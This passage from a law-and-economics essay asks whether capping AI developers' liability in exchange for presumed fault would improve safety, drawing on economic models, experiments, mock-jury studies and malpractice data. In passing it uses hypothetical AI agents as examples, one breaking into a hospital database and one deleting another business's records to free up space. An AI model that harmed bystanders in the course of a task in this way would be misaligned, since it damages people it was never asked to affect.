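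*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how liability affects the care taken by companies with limited assets. A company worth $100 million that could cause billions of dollars of harm can lose at most $100 million, and a legal cap has the same effect on a company that could pay more. Under strict liability, the company in Shavell's model takes no care if its assets are small enough, and gradually more as they grow. Under negligence, it jumps to the best level of care once its assets reach a threshold, which is lower than the harm it might cause.

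This advantage has limits because Shavell's model assumes that care costs effort, not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* shows that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence, because a company that becomes insolvent would have lost that money anyway. In the example, this effect only lowers the asset level at which strict liability works from $4 billion to $3.96 billion, still far above the $2 billion that a fault rule needs. A legal cap doesn't have this effect if the company can pay the capped amount, because the company then bears the full cost of its care.

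A fault rule also rewards only the care that a court can see because, according to Shavell's 2005 survey, a court cannot include in its standard a precaution that it cannot observe. If a developer's safety depends on how seriously its engineers take a strange test result, a jury may never learn how seriously they took it. Strict liability would reward that sort of care, but only up to the cap.

### When moving the burden changes nothing

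The example assumed that careless companies usually escape when victims must prove fault. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, instead assumed that both sides know what the evidence contains, that either side can present it cheaply, and that it settles whether the defendant was careless. In their model, a victim with the burden presents the evidence whenever the defendant was careless, and a defendant with the burden presents it whenever he was careful. Careless defendants lose and careful ones win either way, so moving the burden doesn't affect how much care defendants take.

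If this assumption held for lawsuits against AI developers, the bargain would be bad for safety, because the reversed burden would add nothing and the cap would still reduce the payment. Any safety benefit from the bargain therefore depends on the assumption being false. Hay and Spier state that the result need not hold without it.

On one economic account, courts should choose the burden that makes trials cheaper, which depends on who can present the evidence at lower cost and on how likely the defendant was to have been careful. Suppose defendants are careful 90% of the time and plaintiffs pay 50% more than defendants to gather evidence. The plaintiff should then keep the burden unless the facts the court already knows are at least six times as likely after carelessness as after care. If defendants are still careful 90% of the time but the plaintiff's costs are ten times the defendant's,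 which seems possible for a hospital trying to reconstruct a developer's safety testing, the defendant should have the burden even if the accident is no evidence of carelessness.

Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, studied cases where the evidence is imperfect and one side may have more of it. They measure deterrence as the chance of losing after being careless minus the chance of losing after being careful. Courts maximize this gap by holding the defendant liable whenever the evidence is more likely to have come from a careless defendant than from a careful one. Their earlier paper, *Preponderance of Evidence*, reached a similar conclusion. So a reversed burden should probably keep the ordinary "more likely than not" standard. If a developer had to prove its care beyond reasonable doubt, careful companies would lose too often.

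Their model also explains when silence should count against a defendant. In a worked example, the court sees partial evidence that slightly favors the defendant if taken at face value. Either side might hold the rest, and will hide it if it is damaging to their own case. If the defendant has an 80% chance of holding the rest and the victim only 60%, the defendant's silence is suspicious enough that the court should rule against him. If the victim has the 80% chance, the court should rule for the defendant. A developer that keeps the logs and test results is much closer to the defendant with the 80% chance, so the model supports placing the burden of proof on developers.

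A good judge might reach this result without a statute, but Demougin and Fluet found that courts can also get stuck rejecting partial evidence. If judges never accept it, victims who have nothing stronger don't sue. If one did, the defendant would expect to win without answering, so the judge could infer nothing from his silence and would have no reason to rule differently. A law that puts the burden on defendants breaks this pattern, and so does a judge who announces during the trial how he will rule if nobody produces more evidence. This is an argument for reversing the burden by statute, whether or not liability is capped.

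### Careful companies that lose and careless ones that win

The result depends on how often careful companies can clear themselves, and the example so far assumes they always do. Suppose instead that a careful company, facing presumed fault and the $3 billion cap, fails to prove its care 20% of the time. It then expects to pay $6 million, so care saves it $48 million instead of $54 million. The company still spends the $40 million on care, and would stop only if careful companies lost about 47% of their cases.

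Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2022), in *Do presumptions of negligence incentivize optimal precautions?*, are more optimistic about such errors. They show that negligence gradually turns into no liability as victims have more trouble proving fault, while a presumption of fault gradually turns into strict liability as defendants have more trouble disproving it. Strict liability still induces proper care in their model, so under the presumption defendants keep the incentive to take care even when they struggle to disprove fault.

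A cap removes this protection. Guerra and colleagues assume that the defendant pays for the whole harm. With a $3 billion cap on a $10 billion accident, strict liability is the rule under which the company skips the precaution. The harder it is for careful companies to prove their care, the closer the bargain comes to capped strict liability, the weakest version in the table.

Errors in the other direction, where a court clears a careless company, do more damage. Guerra and colleagues find that if careless defendants can convince the court with false evidence, a presumption of fault can have the same effect as no liability. In the example, the company skips the precaution if careless companies clear themselves more than a third of the time. A large AI developer seems unlikely to forge evidence, partly because employees might report it. The more realistic danger is that a jury mistakes a thick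 file of test reports for care, even though the tests did little to prevent harm.

Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, gives a reason not to reverse the burden. He finds that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, that party's incentive to take care is greatest if the other party, here the victim, has the burden of proof. The example shows how he could be right. Suppose the reversal raised a careless company's losses only from 15% of suits to 30%, and careful companies also began to lose 30%. Without a cap, care would save the company $30 million, exactly as much as before the reversal, so any cap would leave the incentive weaker than before. The case for the bargain therefore depends on courts being able to tell careful companies from careless ones once they have seen the records. If the records are as uninformative to a jury as to the victim, moving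 the burden gains little.

Gómez (2001), in *Burden of Proof and Strict Liability*, points out that many accidents would have happened even if the company had been careful, and he thinks courts in practice make careless defendants pay only for the extra harm. In the example, half of the careless developer's accidents would have happened anyway. If it doesn't have to pay for those, carelessness costs it $27 million under the bargain instead of $54 million, so it skips the precaution. A presumption that the carelessness caused the harm would restore the other $27 million, unless the developer could show which accidents were unavoidable. A bargain that reverses the burden of proof on fault but not on causation may therefore be too weak.

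Gómez also warns that lawmakers tend to reverse the burden for dangerous activities, where he thinks it fits worst. A presumption of fault makes most sense if careful people rarely have accidents. If an activity is dangerous even when done carefully, an accident is poor evidence of carelessness. Suppose one developer in ten is careless and, as in the example, accidents are twice as likely for careless developers as for careful ones. Then 82% of accidents happen to careful developers. He recommends strict liability for such activities, but the cap makes it a weak tool for accidents whose damages far exceed the cap.

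The presumption can still be justified for some types of accident. Gómez accepts that the surrounding circumstances may point to carelessness even when the accident alone does not. An agent breaking into a hospital's database is probably better evidence of poor testing than an agent giving bad advice. This favors rules like Ramakrishnan's, which help the victim only after a clear malfunction, over a presumption for every harm that involves AI.

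### Accidents of very different sizes

The example so far assumes that every accident costs $10 billion. Real accidents vary in size, so a cap has a different effect from a low chance of losing in court. If victims win only 20% of their suits, the company's expected payment falls by the same proportion for small and large accidents, whereas a cap reduces only the largest payments.

Losses are heavy-tailed if rare, very large events make up much of the expected total. Suppose that every accident costs at least $100 million, and that the chance of one costing more than any larger amount is $100 million divided by that amount. One accident in ten then costs more than $1 billion, and one in a thousand costs more than $100 billion. A developer with $100 billion to lose would pay $791 million on average for each accident whose victims win. Under a $1 billion cap, it would pay $330 million. Victims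 would have to win 2.4 times as often to keep its expected payment the same, for example 48% of the time instead of 20%, which looks achievable. But if victims already won more than 42% of the time, reversing the burden of proof could not compensate for the cap even if they then won every case.

The example above raises the fraction $100 million / h to the power of 1. Statisticians call this power the tail exponent, and a lower exponent means that very large accidents are more common. A small change in the exponent matters a great deal.

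| Tail exponent | Accidents above $1 billion | Average payment with a $1 billion cap | Average payment with $100 billion at stake | Victims must win this many times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | $190 million | $200 million | 1.05 |
| 1 | 10% | $330 million | $791 million | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 20% | $432 million | $2.4 billion | 5.6 |

With an exponent of 2, the cap barely lowers the average payment, so even a slight improvement in victims' chances of winning would make the bargain good for safety. With an exponent of 0.7, victims who now win 20% of the time would have to win 112% of the time to offset the cap, which is impossible. In that case, more than half of the average payment without a cap comes from the part of the harm between $10 billion and $100 billion, all of which is above the cap.

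Nobody knows which row describes frontier AI, because there have been too few serious accidents to estimate a tail exponent, and the accidents that worry people most have not happened. Someone who expects AI to cause many moderate harms should find the bargain attractive, while someone who mainly fears catastrophes should not. I suspect that this difference in expectations explains much of the disagreement about liability caps for AI.

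The example also assumes that care prevents accidents of every size equally. Some precautions mostly limit the damage, such as a system that shuts down every copy of an agent after one breaks into a hospital. Suppose that system would cut the harm from $10 billion to $5 billion. Under strict liability with a $3 billion cap, the company would owe $3 billion either way, so it saves nothing by building the system. Under presumed fault, it has a reason to build the system only if courts would consider it careless not to.

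### Cap breakers

A cap breaker, an exception that removes the cap for conduct such as gross negligence, can soften these effects. In the earlier example of a $10 billion accident with presumed fault and a $3 billion cap, if victims prove gross negligence in 20% of suits against a careless company and win the capped amount in another 70%, the company's expected liability is $82 million instead of $54 million.

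If victims must prove gross negligence themselves and succeed in only 2% of suits, carelessness costs the developer $57 million, hardly more than it would without a cap breaker. A cap breaker therefore works best if the developer also has the burden of disproving gross negligence.

The cap breaker also does little to deter ordinary carelessness. It gives a company a strong reason not to be grossly negligent, because the company would then owe full damages. But a company that is only careless keeps its cap, so the cap breaker gives it no added reason to be careful. If skipping the $40 million precaution counts as ordinary carelessness, the cap breaker doesn't affect the decision.

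### Companies that cannot pay

A company can't pay more than its assets, so a legal cap above them changes little. Suppose the developer in the example is a startup worth $1 billion. Under presumed fault, carelessness costs it $18 million, so it skips the $40 million precaution whether the cap is $3 billion or $300 billion. But for a developer worth $500 billion, the $3 billion cap removes most of the liability for a $10 billion accident.

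Compulsory insurance can raise what the startup has at stake. Shavell's 1986 paper explains why the startup would not buy enough insurance voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm, 70% of the premium for full cover would go toward losses they would never have paid themselves. A company that doesn't mind risk would buy no cover.

If the startup must insure up to a $3 billion cap and the insurer can see how careful it is, a fair premium is $54 million for a careless startup and nothing for a careful one, so the startup takes care. If the insurer cannot tell the difference, the premium is the same either way and care saves the startup nothing, compared with $18 million without insurance. Shavell gives the example of a power company worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. It might stop paying for better worker training if the insurer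 would never notice. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches the same conclusion and adds that minimum asset requirements can keep out some companies that ought to take part.

So insurance helps only if insurers are good at inspecting AI developers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks they could be, but not by default. He sets the insurers' efforts to prevent losses against moral hazard, the tendency of insured companies to take less care, and asks which effect is larger. For frontier AI he recommends a narrow mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages a single specialized insurer, ideally one that the developers own together. He would bar pure captives, which are insurers that belong to the company they insure, because a developer that insures itself has not gained an outside inspector. (Trout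 works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.)

Shavell also considers regulators who require the precaution. This avoids the problem of limited assets, since the company must take care before it may operate. It would also work equally well alongside a cap. But the regulator has to know which precautions to require, and a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the harm that remains.

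### How much risky activity companies undertake

A company can be careful each time it releases a model and still release too many. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguishes the level of care from the level of activity. Under a negligence rule, the level of activity is too high because a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway.

In the example, taking care with a release costs $40 million, and the release still causes $100 million of harm on average, so it benefits society only if it is worth more than $140 million. Uncapped strict liability gives the company the same threshold. Under the bargain with presumed fault, a careful company pays only the $40 million, so it goes ahead with a release worth $50 million. Under capped strict liability, it would expect to pay $60 million in damages and would cancel that release. But it would go ahead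 with a release worth $100 million and take no care, causing $200 million of harm on average.

Presumed fault is better at making each release safe, while strict liability gives developers at least some reason to release less. Which effect matters more depends on how much danger remains after developers take all reasonable care. If even a careful release carries a serious risk of catastrophe, the number of releases may matter more than the care taken over each one, and capping liability in exchange for presumed fault does almost nothing to limit that number.

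Kaplow (2011), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, treats the strength of the burden as a trade-off in which making liability more likely deters more harm but also discourages more useful activity. A developer that expects to lose cases despite its care may withhold a product that would have done more good than harm. A cap makes this less likely, which is the most credible economic argument for having one.

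### Does care respond above a very high cap?

Trout's proposal for a cap of around $200 billion relies partly on the claim that a higher cap would reduce activity without making developers more careful. The model allows a rough test of this claim under strict liability, which he proposes, with the accident sizes used above. If doubling safety spending halves the chance of an accident, the best level of spending grows with the square root of the average payment.

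With a tail exponent of 1, doubling the cap to $400 billion raises the average payment by 8% and safety spending by 4%. Trout is roughly right in this case. With a heavier tail (an exponent of 0.7), the average payment rises by 25% and safety spending by 12%. For a company worth $3 trillion, removing the cap would raise safety spending by 15% with an exponent of 1 and by 53% with an exponent of 0.7. These increases are not negligible, though the assumption about how well safety spending works is only a guess.

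The claim that a higher cap would sharply reduce releases but leave care unchanged has a more basic problem. If a higher cap barely changes what a developer expects to pay, it should also barely change how many models the developer releases. Releases would fall sharply without a change in care only if expected payments rose a lot and extra safety spending achieved very little. That could happen if nobody knew how to make a dangerous model safer at any price, but in that case delaying a release is itself a precaution.

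The average also obscures the cap's effect on the precautions it affects most, those that only keep a disaster from growing beyond $200 billion. Under a $200 billion cap, they are worth nothing to the developer. If the tail exponent were 1, a company worth $3 trillion with a 10% yearly chance of an accident would, without the cap, pay up to $27 million a year for a precaution that reliably kept damage from exceeding $200 billion. If the exponent were 0.7, it would pay up to about $409 million.

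Trout's claim fits a fault rule better than the strict liability he recommends. If fault is presumed but the standard is clear and careful developers can prove they met it, a developer will take the required care once the cap is high enough, and raising the cap further will not make it take more.

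## Laboratory and mock-jury experiments

Economists have tested parts of this theory on paid volunteers. Each participant plays a company and decides how much of the money they are given to spend on preventing an accident or limiting its harm. The experimenters measure how this spending changes when they vary the liability rule or the most the company can lose. Other researchers have studied mock jurors, who read about a case and give a verdict. Nobody seems to have tested a liability cap combined with a reversed burden of proof, or how a reversed burden affects care, so the evidence on caps is better than the evidence on burdens.

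### Strict liability against negligence

*An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990) compared strict liability with negligence where only one party could prevent the accident. Under negligence, participants took about the required level of care for 35 rounds, provided the standard wasn't far above the optimal level. Under strict liability, they took too much care in the early rounds and too little in the late ones. Perhaps negligence was easier because it gave them a target. A presumption of fault would keep that target, but courts cannot yet specify exactly how much testing of a frontier model is enough, as an experimenter can specify the required care in a laboratory.

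In that experiment, players who caused accidents paid damages, but the accidents had no victims. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) added real victims. The study recruited 192 students in Jena, Germany, and 180 of them qualified for the main experiment by doing sums. Each player had 40 tokens, worth about €6.70, and in each of ten rounds had a 5% chance of causing an accident that would wipe out another student's money. Paying one token, about 17 cents, cut the chance to 1%.

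Without liability, players bought the precaution 50% of the time on average. They bought it 66% of the time under strict liability and 70% under negligence, and the difference between those two rules was small enough to be chance. Theory predicted 0% without liability and 100% with it, so liability increased precaution by much less than predicted. Most of the increase came from selfish players. Without liability, players were about 16 percentage points less likely to buy the precaution for each extra point of selfishness they reported on a seven-point scale. With liability, selfishness made no clear difference.

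In *Laws and Norms* (Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, 2019), participants could earn money through actions that might cost strangers money. Liability made people more considerate, apparently even when enforcement was too weak to make harmful choices unprofitable. The results also suggest that strict liability did this better than negligence. If companies responded the same way, capped liability would do more for safety than the payments alone imply. But they may not, because a student who harms a stranger spends his own money and feels his own guilt, while a company's managers spend shareholders' money.

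### When the company cannot pay in full

Angelova and colleagues also varied whether the player could afford the damages. The victim's loss was 30 tokens in some sessions, which the player could always cover, and 50 in others, which was always more than the player could pay. This hardly changed how often players bought the precaution. Under strict liability, they bought it 68% of the time when they could pay in full and 64% when they couldn't. Under negligence, the figures were 69% and 72%.

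The model predicted this result. With these odds, the precaution is worth buying under strict liability if the player has at least 25 tokens to lose, and under negligence if he has at least 20. The players always had between 35 and 40, so in effect the experiment tested a cap of 70% to 80% of the harm. In theory, that is high enough to make the precaution worth buying, so the result doesn't show that a lower cap would do no harm.

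In *Efficiency of sharing liability rules* (Garcia, Jacob and Lambert, 2021), 240 participants in Strasbourg, mostly students, played 20 rounds in pairs, as companies that jointly caused pollution. They earned about €21 on average. The pollution was certain, but spending on safety reduced the damage, which was 500 tokens if neither company spent anything. Each company owed half the damage, up to the value of its assets. Safety spending came out of profits that victims couldn't claim, so the assets limited what each company paid in damages much as a legal cap would.

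In half the sessions, each company paid only its own share. In the other half, the companies were jointly and severally liable, so one had to cover what the other could not pay. The table shows average safety spending, with the model's prediction in brackets. The best level of spending for society was 13.0 tokens per company.

| Assets of the two companies | Rule | Richer company spent | Poorer company spent |
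|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 55 | Joint and several | 13.1 (10.7) | 9.0 (10.7) |
| 120 and 55 | Own share only | 12.6 (10.7) | 7.8 (10.7) |
| 120 and 20 | Joint and several | 15.9 (19.6) | 3.1 (0) |
| 120 and 20 | Own share only | 15.5 (16.1) | 0.9 (0) |
| 80 and 20 | Joint and several | 2.1 (0) | 0.6 (0) |
| 80 and 20 | Own share only | 3.4 (0) | 1.4 (0) |

When both companies had too little to lose, they took almost no care. Even the richer one, which could lose 80 tokens of a possible 250-token share, mostly stopped taking care. Players learned to do this over time. Under joint and several liability, the richer company's spending on care fell from 8.4 tokens in the first round to 0.1 in the last. An experiment with only a few rounds could therefore understate the effect of a low cap, and a large company with lawyers and accountants would presumably recognize the incentive sooner than a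 student.

One experiment seems to show the opposite, that limiting liability increases spending on safety. Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter (2016), in *Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules*, gave 160 Strasbourg students 80 tokens a round, worth €8, and let them spend any of them on preventing a 90-token accident. Under unlimited liability, a player who caused the accident paid the full 90 tokens, using a separate €10 fee if necessary. Under limited liability, the player paid only what was left of the 80 tokens. Players spent an average of 33.0 tokens on safety under limited liability and 23.4 under unlimited liability.

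The reason is that, as described earlier, insolvent companies would have lost the money they spent on care anyway. This effect disappears when a company can afford to pay a legal cap. Suppose the same players faced a fixed cap of 45 tokens, half the harm, and had the money to pay it. The accident was 87% likely with no safety spending and 59% likely after spending 20 tokens. Spending nothing would cost 39 tokens on average and spending 20 would cost 46, so the cheapest choice would be to spend nothing on care.

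The result is also fragile. With the experiment's numbers, a player with limited liability did best by spending 40 tokens, but spending 20 was only about a quarter of a euro cent worse per round. Lampach and colleagues acknowledge that the finding may be specific to the numbers they chose. When they hid the exact odds of an accident, the gap closed, with average spending of 28.5 tokens under limited liability and 28.9 under unlimited liability. Frontier AI developers don't know their odds either, so this version is probably more relevant to them.

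The best experimental case for a cap comes from work on auditors, who can face enormous claims when a client's accounts turn out to be false. Koch and Schunk, in *The case for limited auditor liability*, found that limited liability can produce an efficient amount of effort, while unlimited liability produced too much. In *Limiting Auditor Liability?*, a paper on the same question, participants with limited liability could lose only their fee for turning up, while the others could lose their own money. According to Lampach and colleagues, Koch and Schunk found that people were more averse to risk and to unknown odds under unlimited liability.

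This supports Kaplow's concern that heavy liability also discourages useful activity. But the effort was judged "too much" in an experiment where the harm was small and known. An individual who might lose his own money also has more reason to be cautious than a shareholder who owns a small part of many companies.

### Students and companies

In the Jena and Strasbourg experiments, participants risked less than €20 on any one decision. They decided alone, with no investor pressing them to release a product sooner, no competitor about to overtake them, and no regulator able to shut them down. These omissions could bias the results in either direction, since competition weakens care and regulation strengthens it.

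The hardest question about a cap for frontier AI is how developers treat a disaster with perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance and damages many times the cap, and none of these experiments included one. Their accidents happened at least 1% of the time, usually far more often, and the damage was fixed or modest. The Jena experiment gives only a hint, from one comparison among students. In its second half, players with no liability bought more safety when the victim had more to lose, but players who were liable did not. Angelova and colleagues suspect that liability crowded out concern for the victim. If so, a developer's staff might pay less attention to harm above the cap than they would with no liability at all.

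### How jurors treat companies

The bargain's benefit to safety comes from careless companies losing more often, and in the United States juries decide many of these cases. Some evidence suggests that juries already treat companies more harshly. In *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries*, MacCoun ran two simulated trials with citizens on jury duty. The first described the defendant as a poor individual, a wealthy individual or a corporation with the same assets as the wealthy individual. Jurors found the corporation liable significantly more often than the wealthy individual and awarded more against it. An individual's wealth made no difference to the verdict. If juries are similarly hard on AI developers, victims who reach a jury may already do fairly well, and reversing the burden of proof would add less, perhaps too little to make up for the cap.

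The effect of reversing the burden of proof depends heavily on how sure jurors want to be. The legal standard is "more likely than not", but *The Jury and the Risk of Nonpersuasion* discusses findings by Simon and Mahan that judges and jurors disagree about how probable a fact must be. Suppose a juror wants to be 70% sure before ruling for the side with the burden. Reversing the burden would then change the verdict whenever the juror thinks the chance of carelessness is between 30% and 70%, not only when the evidence is evenly balanced. That range might cover most disputes about AI testing.

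The wording of a liability rule also matters. In an experiment reported in the New York University Law Review, Cupp and Polage gave mock jurors the same legal test for a defective product, worded as negligence for some and as strict liability for others. Jurors who heard the negligence version were more likely to find the company liable and awarded more on average. Cupp and Polage suggest that talk of fault stirs jurors' sense of fairness in a way that technical language doesn't. This slightly favors presumed fault over strict liability, because a trial under presumed fault is still about whether the company behaved badly.

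### Who gets the blame when an AI causes harm

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a mock-jury study of generative AI cases. The participants were 199 Americans from the online panel Prolific, all with at least a bachelor's degree, who each received $10 for about 48 minutes. Each participant judged two of four invented accidents with losses of $100,000. In every case, a single company had both developed and deployed the AI system.

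At first, participants could assign some fault to the AI, and 36% did so in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the company, the user and the victim. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%), participants shifted at least part of its share to the user, the victim or both.

For example, three participants began with identical verdicts, giving the company 40%, the user 35%, the victim 10% and the AI 15%, but revised them differently. One moved the AI's whole share to the company, which then had 55%. Another scaled up the other three shares in proportion, leaving the company with 47%. The third cut the company to 30% and raised the victim to 25%. Because scaling up is reasonable, Nguyen and colleagues also did a narrower count that included only the verdicts in which the company ended up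 with less than its proportional share. There were 26 of these out of 95, or 27%.

In the case closest to the hospital accident, two shop owners shared a server. One asked an AI agent to fix his slow website, and the agent deleted the other's business records to free up space. The victim had ignored two emails recommending backups, and participants gave him 41% of the fault on average. Many American states would reduce his damages by that percentage. In states that bar recovery by anyone with half the fault or more, many of these verdicts would have left him with nothing. A developer sued by a hospital would surely ask about the flaw in the hospital's software and about the hospital's backups.

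### Rules on who pays the whole sum

The researchers then told most participants about a legal rule with a sharp threshold. For example, joint and several liability can apply to a company with even 1% of the fault, or, in a common variant, only to a company with at least 51%. Other rules award the victim nothing if he has any of the fault, or if he has at least half of it. Participants could revise their verdicts while a calculator showed how much each party would pay.

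Few participants took the chance to help the victim. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who learned only about rules without a threshold. Pooling the four rules, Nguyen and colleagues estimate that knowing about a threshold made a verdict on the victim's side 3.9 percentage points more likely, but no single rule had a statistically significant effect. Participants who did cross the threshold rarely admitted why. One raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, explaining that the company might have assured the user that his data was safe, though the case never mentioned such an assurance.

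If jurors seldom distort their findings to get a victim paid, they probably won't often invent gross negligence to trigger a cap breaker. The temptation would be greater, though, if a cap left hundreds of injured people compensated for 4% of their losses.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, so that victims don't recover less when blame shifts to a user who can't pay. The Strasbourg pollution experiment, however, gives evidence against that rule as a way to prevent harm when one party is insolvent. Garcia and colleagues found that if at least one company was insolvent, society did better when each paid only its own share. Joint and several liability did better only if both could pay. A frontier developer and a small firm renting its agent would often be a pair in which one company couldn't pay.

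### The victim's chance of winning

These experiments do not measure how often victims would win under a reversed burden of proof. Nguyen and colleagues told participants in one-line statements what each party could have prevented, so they never had to use a burden of proof to resolve missing evidence. Participants also judged alone, without hearing from lawyers or witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. The jump from 15% to 90% in the earlier example therefore remains an assumption.

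The study does show that winning doesn't settle how much victims recover, because a presumption that the company was careless leaves the jury free to blame the victim as well. In the last section's $10 billion example, suppose jurors put 41% of the fault on the victims. Without the bargain, a careless company would then expect to pay $18 million instead of $30 million. With the bargain, it would still expect to pay $54 million, because the remaining $5.9 billion of damages is above the $3 billion cap. But if the law subtracted the victims' share from the capped sum instead, the company would expect to pay only $32 million. It would then skip the precaution, which costs $40 million.

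## Statistical studies of caps and liability shields

Some American states have capped what injured patients can win from doctors, and Congress has barred many lawsuits against makers of small aircraft. Economists have used such changes to measure how reduced liability affects accidents. They usually compare the change in harm in states that passed a law with the change over the same years in states that did not, assuming the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The studies cover practicing doctors, pilots and oil drillers whose livelihoods were at stake, so the evidence is more realistic than an experiment on students. But the method only works for accidents that happen often enough to count, so it cannot measure how a cap affects the risk of a catastrophe.

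### Caps on what patients can win

Most American medical malpractice caps limit noneconomic damages, the money for pain and suffering. Patients can still recover all their medical bills and lost wages. California capped noneconomic damages at $250,000 and Wisconsin at $750,000. These caps don't change the burden of proof, so patients still have to prove negligence.

The clearest evidence that caps make care worse comes from *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022). Nora Freeman Engstrom described an earlier version in Jotwell, an online law journal. Zabinski and Black compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 states that adopted none in those years. Preventable injuries to hospital patients rose by 10% to 15% in the states with new caps, but deaths did not rise. Care got worse gradually,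 which may be why studies of the first years after a cap tended not to detect the change.

The main weakness, which Zabinski and Black concede, is that all five states adopted their caps within a three-year period, so some other change in those states' hospitals could have produced the same pattern. They also counted injuries from billing records, which omit many injuries.

*First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod 2006) compared American births from 1989 to 2001 across states that changed their liability laws at different times. Caps on noneconomic damages raised the rate of Caesarean sections by about 5% and the rate of preventable complications by about 6%. A Caesarean pays roughly twice as much as an ordinary delivery and takes less time. If doctors operate in borderline cases for that reason, the fear of a lawsuit holds them back, and a cap weakens that fear. This differs from the common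 assumption that doctors operate to protect themselves from lawsuits, which would mean that caps reduce Caesareans. A cap could similarly weaken the fear of lawsuits for an AI developer that profits from releasing a model early.

This explanation is more convincing because the caps had no effect on complications that doctors can't prevent, such as a baby in the breech position. Caesareans also fell in the year before a court struck down a cap, which fits the explanation because claims over those births would be judged without the cap.

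The result for complications is fragile. It became less certain when Currie and MacLeod left out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas, and the estimates for caps changed when they ignored other reforms passed at the same time. They also found no effect on the newborns' health scores. The size of the cap seemed to matter. The average cap was about $474,000, and they estimated that a cap of $1.6 million or more would have a negligible effect on Caesareans, though that estimate was marginally significant. This fits the theory, in which a cap does little harm if few losses exceed it.

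### Who shares the bill

Currie and MacLeod's most robust result was a larger effect, in the opposite direction, when states narrowed joint and several liability, the rule that often left the hospital paying the whole sum. The reforms they studied let a patient collect full damages only from a defendant who was at least 50% responsible. Caesareans then fell by about 7% and preventable complications by about 13%. They think the reform worked because each doctor's liability depended more on the doctor's own conduct.

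Later studies broadly agree. In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) counted six results in which such reforms improved obstetric care, three in which they had no detectable effect and none in which they worsened it. In Garcia and colleagues' pollution experiment, making each company liable only for its own share also worked better when one company could not pay.

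This is a reason for caution about Trout's proposal to make the frontier AI developer the only party a victim can sue. A billing firm that can never be liable for its agent has less reason to limit what the agent may do. The effect would be small if the firm can do little to prevent an accident.

### A lower payment or a higher standard

*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) compares caps on noneconomic damages with another reform, in which many states stopped judging doctors by local customs and adopted a national standard. In states where care was worse than average, this switch raised the legal standard. The study uses hospital records from 1979 to 2005 to compare states that changed their rules with states that did not.

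The table shows their simplest estimates of how much each type of harm changed. The second column gives the largest post-cap increase consistent with the data at 95% confidence.

| Type of harm | Change after a cap | Largest plausible increase after a cap | Change after the standard rose in states with poor care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital from selected conditions | +0.8% | +6.6% | −7.6% |
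| Avoidable hospital stays | +0.3% | +4.9% | −47.4% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −2.2% | +5.7% | −12.6% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −1.2% | +6.9% | −40.3% |

None of the changes after a cap was statistically significant. The improvements after a higher standard were much larger, and still ranged from 9% to 42% when Frakes and Jena controlled for other differences between states. Where care was already good, adopting the national standard mostly did not worsen it.

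These improvements seem almost too large to have come from a change in a legal rule. States with unusually poor care might have caught up with the rest anyway. Frakes and Jena looked for signs of catching up before the law changed and found none, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out. They suspect that the new rule worked partly because doctors learned from it what good care was.

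Their explanation for the weak effect of caps, which matters more for AI, is that malpractice law mostly judges doctors by what other doctors do, so the profession sets its own standard. A doctor who follows custom has little risk of liability, with or without a cap. If courts treated common practice as sufficient for AI companies too, a developer facing a presumption of fault could clear itself by showing that it ran the same tests as its competitors. The reversed burden would then make it easier to hold developers liable for falling behind the industry, but it would not improve the industry's practice. To get more care, lawmakers would have to raise the standard as well as reverse the burden.

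### Why most studies of doctors find little

Most studies of malpractice law have found no clear effect on patients. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 of them. Of the 20 that examined deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with the risk of being sued and five found limited evidence of one. Among 12 studies of other measures, such as patient safety, five found a significant link in at least some analyses. An editorial published with the review, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), warned that combining changes in law with other measures of risk, such as insurance premiums, may have biased the results toward finding no effect. It also noted that doctors often misunderstand the law and respond poorly to actual differences in their legal risk.

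In a newer review of more than 100 pieces of evidence, Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps on noneconomic damages generally did not harm patients, though they count Zabinski and Black's study among the exceptions. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, and hospitals benefit from caps, but Mello and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that many older studies used methods now known to give biased results when states adopt a law at different times and its effects vary.

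A study may also find no effect because it was too small. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022) notes that researchers studying rare events may need to pool patients and outcomes to detect an effect on deterrence.

Even if caps have little effect on doctors, AI developers might respond differently. Liability gives doctors only a weak financial incentive to be careful. According to Engstrom, only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six valid claims receives nothing. Insurance covers most of the payments, and premiums usually don't depend on a doctor's own record. Doctors instead fear the lawsuit itself, which takes time and damages their reputation. A large AI developer would probably pay much of a judgment from its own funds, so a cap would change its costs more directly.

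When victims almost never win, a cap removes little of what a careless company expects to pay. With a reversed burden, victims would win much more often, so the same cap would remove much more. The results from medicine, where few victims are paid, therefore understate how much deterrence would be lost by adding a cap to a reversed burden.

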